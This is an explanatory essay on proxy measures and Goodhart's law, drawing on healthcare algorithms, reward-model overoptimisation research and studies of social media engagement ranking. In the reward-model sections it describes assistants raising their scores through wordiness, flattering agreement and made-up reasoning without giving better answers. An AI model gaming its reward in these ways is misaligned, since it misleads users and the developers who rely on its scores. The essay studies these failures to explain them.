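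The company that made the algorithm repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the company and the researchers changed only the model's target, to an index that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. These figures concern who would get a place in the programme and don't measure how much a place helped anyone.

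Researchers have since looked for ways to catch a bad target earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents AEq, a statistic that compares how readily a model can learn from different groups' data. AEq differed by 0.47 between high-risk Black and white patients when the target was total cost, but the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero when the target was the number of chronic conditions. A designer could therefore use AEq to compare candidate targets before choosing one, provided the candidates already include a better target.

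### Label bias

Suppose that each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of spending a year for patients in group A, but only $1,600 for patients in group B, who find it harder to get care. A patient in group A with four conditions and a patient in group B with five would then both have a predicted cost of $8,000, and the programme would treat them as equally needy.

This is label bias: the relation between the proxy and the construct differs between groups, so equal scores mean unequal need. Mhasawade, D’Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, give a formal definition. Let *N* be need, *C* the recorded cost and *G* the group. Let *s* be the best possible prediction of *C* from the available data, including *G*. Cost is then a biased label for need if

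E[*N* | *s*, *G* = A] ≠ E[*N* | *s*, *G* = B],

where E stands for an average and the bar means "among people with". At a score of $8,000 the left side is 4 and the right side is 5. An accuracy test compares *s* with *C*. Since *N* appears nowhere in that comparison, even perfect predictions of cost on unlimited data would leave the bias hidden.

Illness leads to spending. If a patient's group affected spending only through illness, equally ill patients would have the same average spending in both groups, and cost would be an unbiased label. But group also affects spending through access to care, so average spending can differ between equally ill patients in the two groups. Some proxies are causes of what they stand for instead of effects, as when blood pressure stands in for later heart disease. These proxies can mislead if group also affects heart disease other than through blood pressure,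 for example through smoking.

A second label, such as the number of chronic conditions, can reveal differences in health between patients with the same score. Suppose this number depends only on a patient's health, apart from random noise. If Black patients have more conditions than white patients with the same score, the two groups' health must differ too. Finding no gap would be weaker evidence that their health is the same, because a noisy label can hide a real difference.

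Adding race to a model to fix an apparent unfairness can make label bias worse. Mhasawade and colleagues trained a model to predict cost from a synthetic version of the hospital's data, without using race. In the synthetic data, white patients cost more than Black patients with the same score. A team that trusted cost might conclude that the model was unfair to white patients and add race as an input. When the researchers added race, costs at the 55th percentile became equal, but the gap in chronic conditions widened. Presumably the model had learned that Black patients cost less and lowered their scores.

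Using race as an input can also have the opposite effect. In the data used in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, underreporting of family history differed by race, and an algorithm that ignored race underestimated Black participants' risk. Including race raised Black participants' share of the top half of predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%. The fault in this case was in an input, while in the hospital case it was in the target. A general rule for or against using race would be wrong in one of these cases.

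The causal method for finding label bias requires a good understanding of the causes and at least one unbiased label for comparison. Mhasawade and colleagues leave open what to do when either is missing. Even the number of chronic conditions may be a somewhat biased label, because doctors record only the conditions they diagnose. If Black patients' illnesses went undiagnosed more often, the true gap in health was probably larger than the study found.

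### A correct record of the wrong quantity

A target can mislead even when the records are accurate and concern the right kind of event. In the mid-1990s Rich Caruana, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, helped train models to assist doctors in deciding which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The target was death, and there was no reason to think that anyone had miscounted the deaths. One model predicted them with an AU-ROC of 0.86. A second program produced readable rules from the same data, including one that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

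In the records, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients because doctors often sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that admitted patients by the risk predicted from these records would have given those with asthma low priority for the care that was keeping them alive.

Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, uses this case to argue that doctors and models often have different targets. The doctors wanted to know how likely each patient would be to die if everyone received the same care, which is counterfactual because patients did not all receive the same care. The model learned how likely patients were to die given the care they actually received. Tal calls this mismatch target specification bias.

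When cost is used as a measure of illness, choosing a better label solves much of the problem, because cost and illness are different kinds of thing. Here the desired and recorded targets are both deaths, so there is no obviously better label. In a later summary, Tal adds that improving the data tends to make this bias more pronounced, because the benefit of intensive care is real and better records show it more clearly.

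A doctor deciding whom to refer for possible skin cancer wants to know what a timely test would find, but a model trained on biopsy results learns who receives a diagnosis. Black patients in the United States are typically diagnosed at a later stage, so the model may miss their early cancers even if every biopsy result is correct.

Tal argues that even ideal records only stand in for the target, so fitting the records, as the pneumonia model did, is not a learning system's whole job. He points out that physicists handle the same problem with clocks. The official definition of a second refers to a caesium atom undisturbed by heat, gravity or other atoms, which no laboratory can provide. Physicists therefore estimate how far each atomic clock departs from the ideal. For instance, they vary the density of the atoms and calculate what the clock would do at zero density.

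The equivalent for pneumonia would be an estimate of how patients with asthma would fare under ordinary care. Hospitals can't ethically withhold intensive care to find out, so researchers would have to combine the records with medical knowledge about what the treatment does. The estimate would be rougher and would depend on assumptions that researchers couldn't confirm from the records alone, but it would tell doctors what they need to know.

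### When people disagree about the construct

All these tests compare a measure with some understanding of the construct, but people may understand it differently, and no correlation can show which understanding is right. A count of chronic conditions, for example, gives high blood pressure the same weight as heart failure, whereas one doctor might define need by the severity of an illness, another by how much pain it causes, and a third by how much treatment could still achieve.

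Jacobs and Wallach describe some constructs as essentially contested and give fairness as an example. Researchers have proposed many mathematical definitions of fairness and argued over them as if they were rival ways to measure one thing. Jacobs and Wallach think the researchers are disagreeing about what fairness is, and that mathematical language makes it harder for the people affected to join this dispute over values. Jacobs and Wallach find it more practical to require designers to state which understanding they are using than to insist, as some traditions in social science do, on a single understanding before anyone measures anything.

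Wallach and colleagues similarly argue for writing down the systematised concept. Anyone can object to the sentence "need means next year's spending", including the many patients who could not find fault with a trained model. Tools can also help, such as the open-source hiring simulator in *Fairness-Aware Interactive Target Variable Definition*, which is meant for people without technical training as well as for developers.

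A stated definition can also prevent false comparisons. Mathematical benchmarks for AI systems reflect different ideas of mathematical skill. MATH is described in terms of problem-solving abilities, while FrontierMath is described in terms of AI's potential contributions to mathematical research. Two systems could rank differently on the two benchmarks without either result being wrong.

This reply leaves the dispute unresolved, including who should have the final say. The health-cost case also suggests that openness is not enough. The use of cost was public, since the actuaries had published an evaluation based on it in 2016. Researchers found the bias only when they obtained both the scores and patients' health records and compared them.

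## Why does optimising a measure pull it away from what people value?

Health costs were a poor measure of need before anyone built software around them. Other measures start out good and get worse because people try to optimise them. This is usually called Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, an economist who worked at the Bank of England. In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, he wrote that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". For example, a central bank might notice that spending in the economy rises and falls with the amount of money in a certain kind of account. If the bank restricts those accounts to hold spending down, people can save and borrow in other ways, and the pattern disappears.

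The popular, shorter form of Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is too sweeping, because a school can still learn something from test scores after it sets a target for them. It also covers failures with quite different causes, which *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts into four forms.

| Form | What breaks the link between measure and goal | Example |
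|---|---|---|
| Regressional | High scores are partly due to error | A basketball team drafts players by height alone, and they play less well than their height suggests |
| Extremal | Very high scores occur in unfamiliar conditions, where the old relation fails | Longer answers are usually more helpful, but someone with a burnt hand gets ten pages |
| Causal | Somebody changes the score in a way that doesn't change the goal | A teacher raises pupils' marks, and they have learned nothing more |
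| Adversarial | People with aims of their own exploit the measure | A government pays for dead cobras, and people breed cobras to kill |

The basketball case comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents. The cobra story, set in colonial India, may be a legend. Manheim and Garrabrant connect the adversarial form with the social scientist Donald Campbell's observation that the more a social statistic is used in decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it.

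The causal form can occur without cheating. A maths test may predict a later exam partly because some pupils are better at taking tests. If a teacher trains the whole class in test-taking, that difference shrinks and the maths test becomes a weaker predictor of the exam, though the pupils may still be better off.

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* argues that this kind of pressure arises wherever pursuing a goal in a complex system depends on optimising an imperfect proxy, from government to evolution. The amount of harm depends on the errors in the proxy and on how strongly it is optimised.

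### Why the top score is partly luck

A website wants to recommend articles that readers will value. Let *V* be an article's value, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The site can't observe *V*, but it has a rating *U* = *V* + noise, where the noise also has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If both follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution, the expected value of an article with a given rating is

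E[*V* | *U*] = *U* × Var(*V*) / (Var(*V*) + Var(noise)) = *U* / 2.

An article that the site picks because *U* = 3 therefore has an expected value of 1.5. Half of its lead over the average article is luck. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that when this is the only problem, a higher proxy score always means a higher expected value. The article's value will fall short of its rating on average, but the site is still right to recommend the article with the highest rating.

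Manheim and Garrabrant regard this form as unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* describes it as the easiest to correct, because the site can use Bayes' rule, as the formula does. The correction can change the site's choice when some ratings are noisier than others. Another article might have a rating of only 2.5, but from so many readers that the noise variance is 0.25. Its expected value is then 2.5 × 1/1.25 = 2.0, so the site should prefer it.

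This fairly harmless result depends on the normal distribution, in which enormous errors almost never happen. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's distribution, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

In a simplified example of how this can happen, a software fault affects one rating in 1,000 and raises the standard deviation of the noise in those ratings from 1 to 10.

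| Rating | Expected value of the article |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 1.56 |
| 8 | 0.08 |

Non-faulty ratings of 8 are so rare that an article rated 8 almost certainly has a faulty rating, which gives almost no information about its value. The problem gets worse as the site searches through more articles. Among a million articles, the top-rated one would typically have a rating of about 33 and an expected value of about 0.3. Without the fault, the top-rated article's expected value would be about 3.4.

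### What the measure leaves out

A measure with no noise can also mislead. A feed might fill an hour of someone's evening, with a share *a* going to videos and the rest, *b* = 1 − *a*, to news from friends. She values the hour at √*a* + √*b*, so the first minutes of either are worth more to her than the last. The feed uses *a*, the share of the hour she spends on videos, as a proxy for that value.

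| Share of videos (the proxy) | Share of news from friends | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.41 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.34 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Raising the proxy from 0.2 to 0.5 makes her evening better. Beyond 0.5, each extra minute of video makes it worse, and at 0.8 her evening is only as good as it was at 0.2, although the proxy has quadrupled. A company that had only tried shares between 0.2 and 0.5 would have seen the proxy and the value rise together.

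*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this effect. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world. More of any attribute is better, but limited resources force trade-offs. A designer gives a machine a proxy that rises with some attributes and ignores at least one, and the machine raises the proxy as far as it can. If the world settles into a final state, every ignored attribute ends at its lowest possible level, because the machine could use anything left of it to raise the proxy further. The main theorem is that the machine will eventually push total value below any given level, provided that an ignored attribute can fall far enough. This holds for any method of optimisation and any choice of which attributes to include.

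One of their examples is a feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best feed would have 5 of each, for a total of 20. A feed that maximises only revenue and engagement quality has about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1.

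The theorem depends on compactness, which loosely means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This is plausible when people care less about an attribute the more of it they have. The condition fails if the value of the evening is *a* + *b*, because each added minute of video then makes up exactly for a lost minute of news, and the value stays at 1 however high the proxy goes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that when the condition fails, at least one proxy can rise without limit, or to its maximum, while total value keeps returning to an acceptable level.

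The ignored attribute must also be able to get very bad. In the example, news from friends can't fall below zero minutes, so the value never drops below 1. Losing an hour of news is less serious than losing one's health. The theorem concerns what happens eventually, so a designer can't use it to predict when the decline will begin, or whether it will begin at all in practice.

In a 2026 review of the theorem, Neth objected that it covers too narrow a class of proxies, since a proxy might include everything people care about in a simplified form. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) responded in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, finding conditions under which such proxies can also be catastrophic. They also studied proxies that are right about almost every state of the world. In their example, two trains approach a junction with four possible settings. People rate the best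 setting 0.9 and the one that causes a crash 0. A proxy could match their ratings for the three safe settings but rate the crash 1.0. It would pass any check that tolerated one error in four, and a sufficiently powerful optimiser would choose the crash. The example doesn't show that training is likely to produce such a proxy.

Another small error with large effects is to reward a means as well as the end it serves. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a mathematical example in which a proxy gives a small reward for reaching an intermediate state. The policy that scores best on the proxy stays in that state instead of going on to the goal.

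A measure can also leave out how much people like something. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that shows a user two items per visit and counts whether she picks either. Everyone mildly likes the popular items, while a few people love the niche ones and the rest slightly dislike them. When people who love the niche items are rare enough, showing only popular items maximises engagement. If the platform values each visit at 99% of the one before, a policy that starts by showing one item of each kind and adapts to what the user picks has 0.12% less engagement than the popular-only policy but gives users 53.4% more utility.

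Much of that gain comes from assuming that fans love niche items more than almost anyone realistically could. If fans make up 1% of users, then in the model each gets a base utility of 99 from a niche item, compared with 1 from a popular one. But in many simulations with other distributions, showing only popular items still greatly reduced users' utility for a tiny gain in engagement.

### Over-optimised reward models

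The reward models that developers use to train AI assistants are useful for studying these effects, because researchers can optimise against them as hard as they like. Asking people to judge every result would be expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They treated its scores as the truth and called them "gold". They used its choices between pairs of answers to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and then optimised a language model's answers to score highly on the proxies.

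The researchers optimised answers for the proxy's score in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model generates *n* answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. In reinforcement learning, repeated adjustments to the language model make high-scoring answers more likely. The researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the answers had moved from the original model's. It is zero if the probabilities of all answers are unchanged and grows as they shift. For best-of-*n*, it is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

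As optimisation went on, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

The coefficient α describes the early gains and β the later losses. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gold score under best-of-*n* would peak at *d* = 2, or when choosing from about 150 answers. With 60,000 answers, it would be a third below the peak. The researchers fitted the best-of-*n* formula to samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

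Regressional errors with normal noise couldn't explain the fall, because the gold score would have kept rising with the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal errors. A reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and then give high scores to answers longer than any in its training data. Larger proxy models and more training data both raised the gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. Increasing the language model from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters didn't noticeably worsen the over-optimisation.

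Those experiments used models from the GPT-3 family. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and newer proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They used up to 300,000 comparisons between answers to 1,000 varied requests, and asked how the attainable gain depends on the amount of data. Their answer is roughly

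gain ∝ √min(ln *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the KL divergence that the developer allows. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in their results, and it held for both noisy and noiseless preferences.

Adding data therefore increases the attainable gain only slowly. If every comparison were relevant to every request, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would double ln *M* and raise the attainable gain by about 41%. The developer could also let *K* double, but letting it grow faster than ln *M* would bring no further gain and would risk over-optimisation.

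Developers can also train an assistant directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model, as in direct preference optimisation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that these methods still degrade in a similar way when the assistant moves far from its starting point. It lists wordiness, flattering agreement and made-up reasoning among the ways an assistant's score can rise without its answers improving.

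Both sets of experiments used a model as the gold standard. They show what happens when a proxy departs from the judgments it learned from, but Gao and colleagues acknowledge a second gap, between those judgments and what people want. A rater may choose an answer that only looks right, and a gold score would not reveal the mistake.

### Limiting the damage

The simplest remedy is to stop early. In the example of the evening feed, the company would stop at *a* = 0.5. But the proxy rises as smoothly after that point as before it, so someone has to measure the real value periodically to know when to stop. Stopping too soon gives up real improvements.

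Developers of assistants more often try to keep the model close to a policy they trust, usually the model as it was before optimisation. They may subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence from that policy. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this worked much like stopping optimisation early. At a given divergence, the penalty raised proxy scores but did not measurably improve gold scores, though the researchers warn that other training settings might give different results.

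Staying close to the original policy also limits the benefit. Aouad and colleagues prove that, if the true rewards of possible answers are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no policy within a divergence of *K* can gain more than σ√(2*K*). A limit of 2 allows a gain of at most 2σ, and doubling that gain to 4σ requires a limit of 8. A small limit doesn't guarantee safety either. Gao and colleagues note that a tiny but well-aimed change could alter behaviour substantially, and that reinforcement learning uses far more divergence than best-of-*n* to get similar results, so a limit that suits one method may not suit the other.

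A quantiliser, which Cross and colleagues recommend considering, limits optimisation in another way. It picks at random from the top-scoring share of the options that a trusted policy might choose. If that share is the top 10%, no option can become more than ten times as likely as it was under the trusted policy, so a disaster with a one-in-a-million chance would have at most a one-in-100,000 chance. However, the system usually passes over the best option even when the proxy is right, and it can make an already dangerous trusted policy more dangerous.

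Designers can also build a system to treat its stated objective as evidence about what they want. Suppose the feed's designers wrote "more video" after seeing only evenings with video shares between 0.2 and 0.5. Their instruction fits value being *a* or √*a* + √*b* equally well. More video increases value under both formulas up to a share of 0.5, but beyond that it lowers value under the second, so a cautious system would stop there or ask. The system needs a list of candidate objectives and a judgment of how likely each one is. It may be confidently wrong if the true objective isn't on the list, but a very broad list may make it ask too often to be useful.

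Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two further remedies. In the first, the machine holds every ignored attribute constant, so raising a suitable proxy also raises total value. But the machine would have to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed. In the second, people keep changing the proxy to cover whatever matters most at the moment. In the evening feed, that means asking for more video at a share of 0.2 and stopping at 0.5, where an extra minute of either is worth the same. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small steps of this kind bring improvement if the machine wastes nothing and works slowly enough for people to react. If it may waste resources, the safest choice in the worst case is to switch it off at once.

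Collecting fresh ratings during training applies the same idea to reward models. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting training into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises the final gold score by β*d* ln *k*. This doesn't reduce the regressional part of the error, and each round requires new ratings. Aouad and colleagues also mention combining several reward models, or lowering the scores of uncertain answers. Either should help where the models' errors differ, but if all the models were trained on ratings from people who like flattery, they will probably all score flattery highly.

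### When creators respond to the measure

Creators change what they post on a feed in response to its ranking. Jonah Peretti of BuzzFeed complained to Facebook in 2018 that its new metric encouraged publishers to make divisive material. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) studies this adversarial form of the problem with a model in which creators compete for recommendations.

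Each creator decides how much to invest in quality and how much to use tricks such as clickbait or outrage. Both increase engagement, and tricks do so more cheaply. In one version of the model,

engagement = quality + tricks

user's utility = quality − tricks/*t* + α

creator's cost = quality + γ × tricks,

where *t* is the user's tolerance for tricks, α is what she gets from a post with no effort behind it, and γ is between 0 and 1. She leaves if her utility falls below zero. The platform knows this, so it recommends the most engaging post that she will still accept.

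Suppose that tricks take no effort (γ = 0), *t* is 2 and α is 1. A creator who makes a post of quality 0.5 can add 3 units of tricks before the user leaves. The post's engagement is then 3.5, and the user's utility is 0.5 − 1.5 + 1 = 0. Without tricks, the same post would give her a utility of 1.5, but its engagement would be only 0.5, so it would lose the competition. If the platform instead chose at random among acceptable posts, creators would gain nothing from tricks or quality. They would put no effort into their posts, and each post would give the user a utility of 1.

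Engagement ranking therefore leaves her worse off than random recommendation. Immorlica and colleagues prove that this holds whenever all users are alike and α is positive, even if tricks cost something. If α is zero or negative, she gets zero either way. With two types of user, engagement ranking can leave users better or worse off than random recommendation. In a version of the model based on watch time, the researchers construct cases where the two types have fairly similar tolerance for tricks and engagement ranking gives users more, and others where their tolerance differs enough that it gives them less.

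When all users are alike, making tricks take more effort can lower the average quality of what users consume, because creators still use tricks to compete and have less effort left for quality. The researchers suggest that platforms might therefore improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, as X has done, so that creators no longer have to work out how to game them. Ranking directly by quality would improve it further unless tricks take no effort, but platforms often can't observe quality. With enough different types of user, ranking by quality can also produce more engagement than ranking by engagement.

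The model assumes that people can see the tricks in a post before they decide whether to read it. Real clickbait works because they can't, so a real user's utility might fall below zero, which never happens in the model.

Immorlica and colleagues predicted that posts with more tricks also tend to have higher quality, and checked this against survey data from 1,730 Twitter users. They used the author's apparent anger to represent tricks and the number of likes to represent quality. In the personalised feed the two were weakly correlated, at 0.13, which fits the prediction. But readers may like a tweet because it is angry, in which case the correlation is weak evidence about quality.

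## Do clicks and ratings show what is good for the people who give them?

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which are inferred from what people do (such as liking an angry tweet), from stated preferences, which are what people say they want when asked. Feeds rely mainly on revealed preferences. Developers of AI assistants also use ratings, which are closer to stated preferences. People can be wrong about what is good for them in both cases, but they tend to be wrong in different ways.

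### The case for watching what people do

Behavioural data is plentiful because every scroll leaves a record, whereas a platform can survey its users about only a tiny fraction of posts. Behaviour is also harder to fake than a survey answer because it takes time. A person can easily say in a survey that she loves documentaries, but watching them takes up her evening. Organised groups can still fake likes and shares.

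Engagement ranking also keeps people coming back. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, collected public evidence after a day-long workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Several platforms reported that users with roughly chronological feeds spent much less time on the platform and were less likely to keep using it. In experiments in 2020, such feeds reduced the time people spent on Facebook by 20% and on Instagram by 10% over three months. The ordinary feeds in these comparisons also used signals other than engagement, so the results don't isolate the effect of ranking by engagement.

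In Hendrix's interview *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (2024), Jonathan Stray argued that people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it. He said a click is weaker evidence because it doesn't show what the person experienced after reading the article or watching the video.

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical model of two million Netflix users' choices to estimate the effect of replacing the company's recommender. Viewing would fall by 4% if Netflix went back to the kind of algorithm it used a decade earlier, by 12% if it showed everyone the most popular titles, and by 16% if it recommended titles at random. Better recommendations evidently help people find things they will watch. The researchers expect this to benefit viewers too, but they don't put a precise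 value on the benefit because their model doesn't separate the different ways a recommendation can lead someone to watch.

Algorithms are only part of the reason that poor material does well. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low quality news*, a study of seven social media platforms, found that a user's lower-quality news posts drew more engagement on average than the same user's better ones, even where no algorithm ranked the posts. People apparently find such posts hard to resist, though they may wish they hadn't engaged with them.

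### When a longer visit is a worse one

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after noticing that a guest has emptied it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping that the host will take the bowl away.

Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. If a post appeals to the impulsive self, she moves on to the next post without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the reflective self decides. Let *v* be the average value of a post to the reflective self while she still wants to be there, and *W* the value of what she could be doing instead. After each post there is a probability *q* that she still wants more. The probability that a post hooks her impulsive self is *p*, which the researchers call the content's "moreishness".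 Then

average posts per visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

average net value of a visit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

In both formulas, the first term covers the part of the visit she wants, and the second covers the scrolling she does after she has had enough. If the net value would be negative, she doesn't open the app. Here is an example with *v* = 1.5 and *W* = 1.

| Feed | *q* | *p* | Posts per visit | Net value |
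|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.929 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| Extremely moreish | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Keeping the feed interesting for longer and making it more moreish both lengthen the average visit from 10 posts to 14. A platform that measures only the length of visits can't tell that the first change helped her and the second removed most of the benefit she got from a visit. With the extremely moreish feed, a visit would last 19 posts and leave her worse off by 4, so she stays away. This may be why some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts. If the platform can change only *p*, visits reach their maximum length of 15 posts when their net value to her is zero, just before the point at which she quits.

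Moreish posts can also be enjoyable. Suppose more moreish posts are more valuable to the reflective self, so that *v* = 1.5 + 0.4*p*. Raising *p* from 0 to 0.5 then increases the net value of a visit from 5 to 6. Raising *p* above 0.5 makes visits longer but lowers their net value.

The model gives some support to Stray's argument about people who return. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, so returning is better evidence of value than staying on. But returning only shows that a visit seems better than nothing, since a user returns whether the net value she gets is 1 or 7. The model also assumes that users can predict what a visit will be worth to them, and someone who opens an app out of habit may not have thought about it.

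The researchers treat the preferences a person has on reflection as her real ones. That is a judgment about what is good for her, and a person who enjoys an aimless evening might reject it.

### What Twitter's users said about their feeds

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) looked for a gap between behaviour and stated preferences on Twitter, now X. They recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement algorithm would have shown each person, hiding them while it did so. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed.

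Participants then judged all these tweets in random order. For each one, they described the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If they considered a tweet political, they also rated its leaning, whether it was hostile to the author's opponents, and how it made them feel about each side. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. The table shows how the tweets the algorithm chose differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

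| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of their own side | +0.08 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

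People slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, so the audit doesn't show that engagement ranking generally gives people tweets they don't want. But its political tweets expressed much more anger than those in the chronological feed (0.75 standard deviations), and people wanted to see them less. Twitter had nevertheless found in its own experiments that users spend more time on the platform with the engagement feed.

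The researchers also simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They gave each tweet 1 point if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want more, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents. The feed contained less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side. Giving people what they ask for may therefore reinforce the views they already hold.

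This simulation could choose from only about 20 tweets per person, and the engagement algorithm had picked half of them. Readers might have welcomed polite tweets from their opponents if more had been available. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, they reduced hostility without showing readers more tweets from their own side.

The audit has other limits. It captured each person's feed at a particular moment, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The algorithm also influenced the chronological feed, since people often follow accounts that it has shown them. And judgments of single tweets don't measure what a feed does to someone over several weeks. Measuring that requires experiments that change the feed, which researchers have since run on X.

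### Weeks without Facebook

A more direct way to find out whether people benefit from a habit is to have some of them stop. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) did this before the 2018 American midterm elections, in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*. According to a working-paper version of the same title, they asked 2,844 Facebook users how much money they would want to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, then randomly chose some of them to do it and checked that they did.

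The people who left Facebook watched more television alone and spent more time with family and friends. They knew less about the news, their political views became less polarised, and they reported greater well-being. They generally went back afterwards, but used Facebook much less than before. They also wanted less money than before to give it up. Economists often use that amount to measure what something is worth to people, and Allcott and colleagues suggest that such measures may overstate the benefit of Facebook.

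Later experiments found small effects. Business Today's *Switch off feel better* (2026) reports that researchers working with Meta recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 presidential election. The treatment group stayed off the platform for six weeks and the control group for only the first week. Allcott, Stroud and Tucker (2025) report that the longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. If scores follow the normal distribution, the Facebook effect would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

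The small average effect may hide larger effects on some people. Exploratory analysis suggested that the Facebook effect came from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25. Participants knew whether they had left, which may have affected their answers. Those who left also lost the whole platform, including friends' messages and news, so we can't tell from the experiments how much of the effect came from ranking posts by engagement.

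Someone may feel better without Facebook and still return because her friends organise everything there, so going back doesn't prove that the improvement was imaginary.

### One signal to interpret the others

Even if clicks are ambiguous, a platform may be able to interpret them using a signal it trusts more. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) tried this on Twitter with data from millions of users. They treated value as a hidden yes-or-no property of each recommended tweet, and assumed that a user who presses "See less often" on a tweet almost certainly doesn't value it.

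A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this helps. Suppose people press the button on 2% of the tweets they don't value and never on those they do, whatever else they do with a tweet. Then

P(not valued | behaviour) = P(button | behaviour) / P(button | not valued).

| Behaviour | Share of these tweets with the button pressed | Probability that the user values the tweet |
|---|---|---|
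| Retweet | 0.1% | 95% |
| Reply | 0.6% | 70% |
| Click | 0.8% | 60% |

The real model learned the same order from the data, with a retweet as stronger evidence of value than a reply, and a reply as stronger evidence than a click. It can also account for combinations of actions, which a weighted sum can't. A platform could then rank tweets by the probability that the user values them.

In practice, nobody knows the 2% figure, so the researchers estimated its equivalent by comparing tweets that Twitter had recommended at random with tweets its algorithm had chosen. They had to specify how much more often users valued the algorithm's choices, which is close to what they wanted to find out. They warn that the method is rough because, for instance, an algorithm trained to get clicks may get more of them for reasons unrelated to value.

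The result also depends on who uses the controls. On most platforms, at most a few percent of users use any control other than following, according to Cunningham and colleagues, and some use controls strategically to hide other people's posts. Someone who watches videos until two in the morning and regrets it may never press "See less often", because at the time she wanted to see more.

### Asking users, and grading the posts

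Platforms can also ask people directly about a random sample of posts. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop did so, then trained models to predict users' answers about other posts. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between its predictions and the real answers, which means the predictions accounted for only about 4% of the variation in answers. Even weak predictions can be useful across millions of posts, though.

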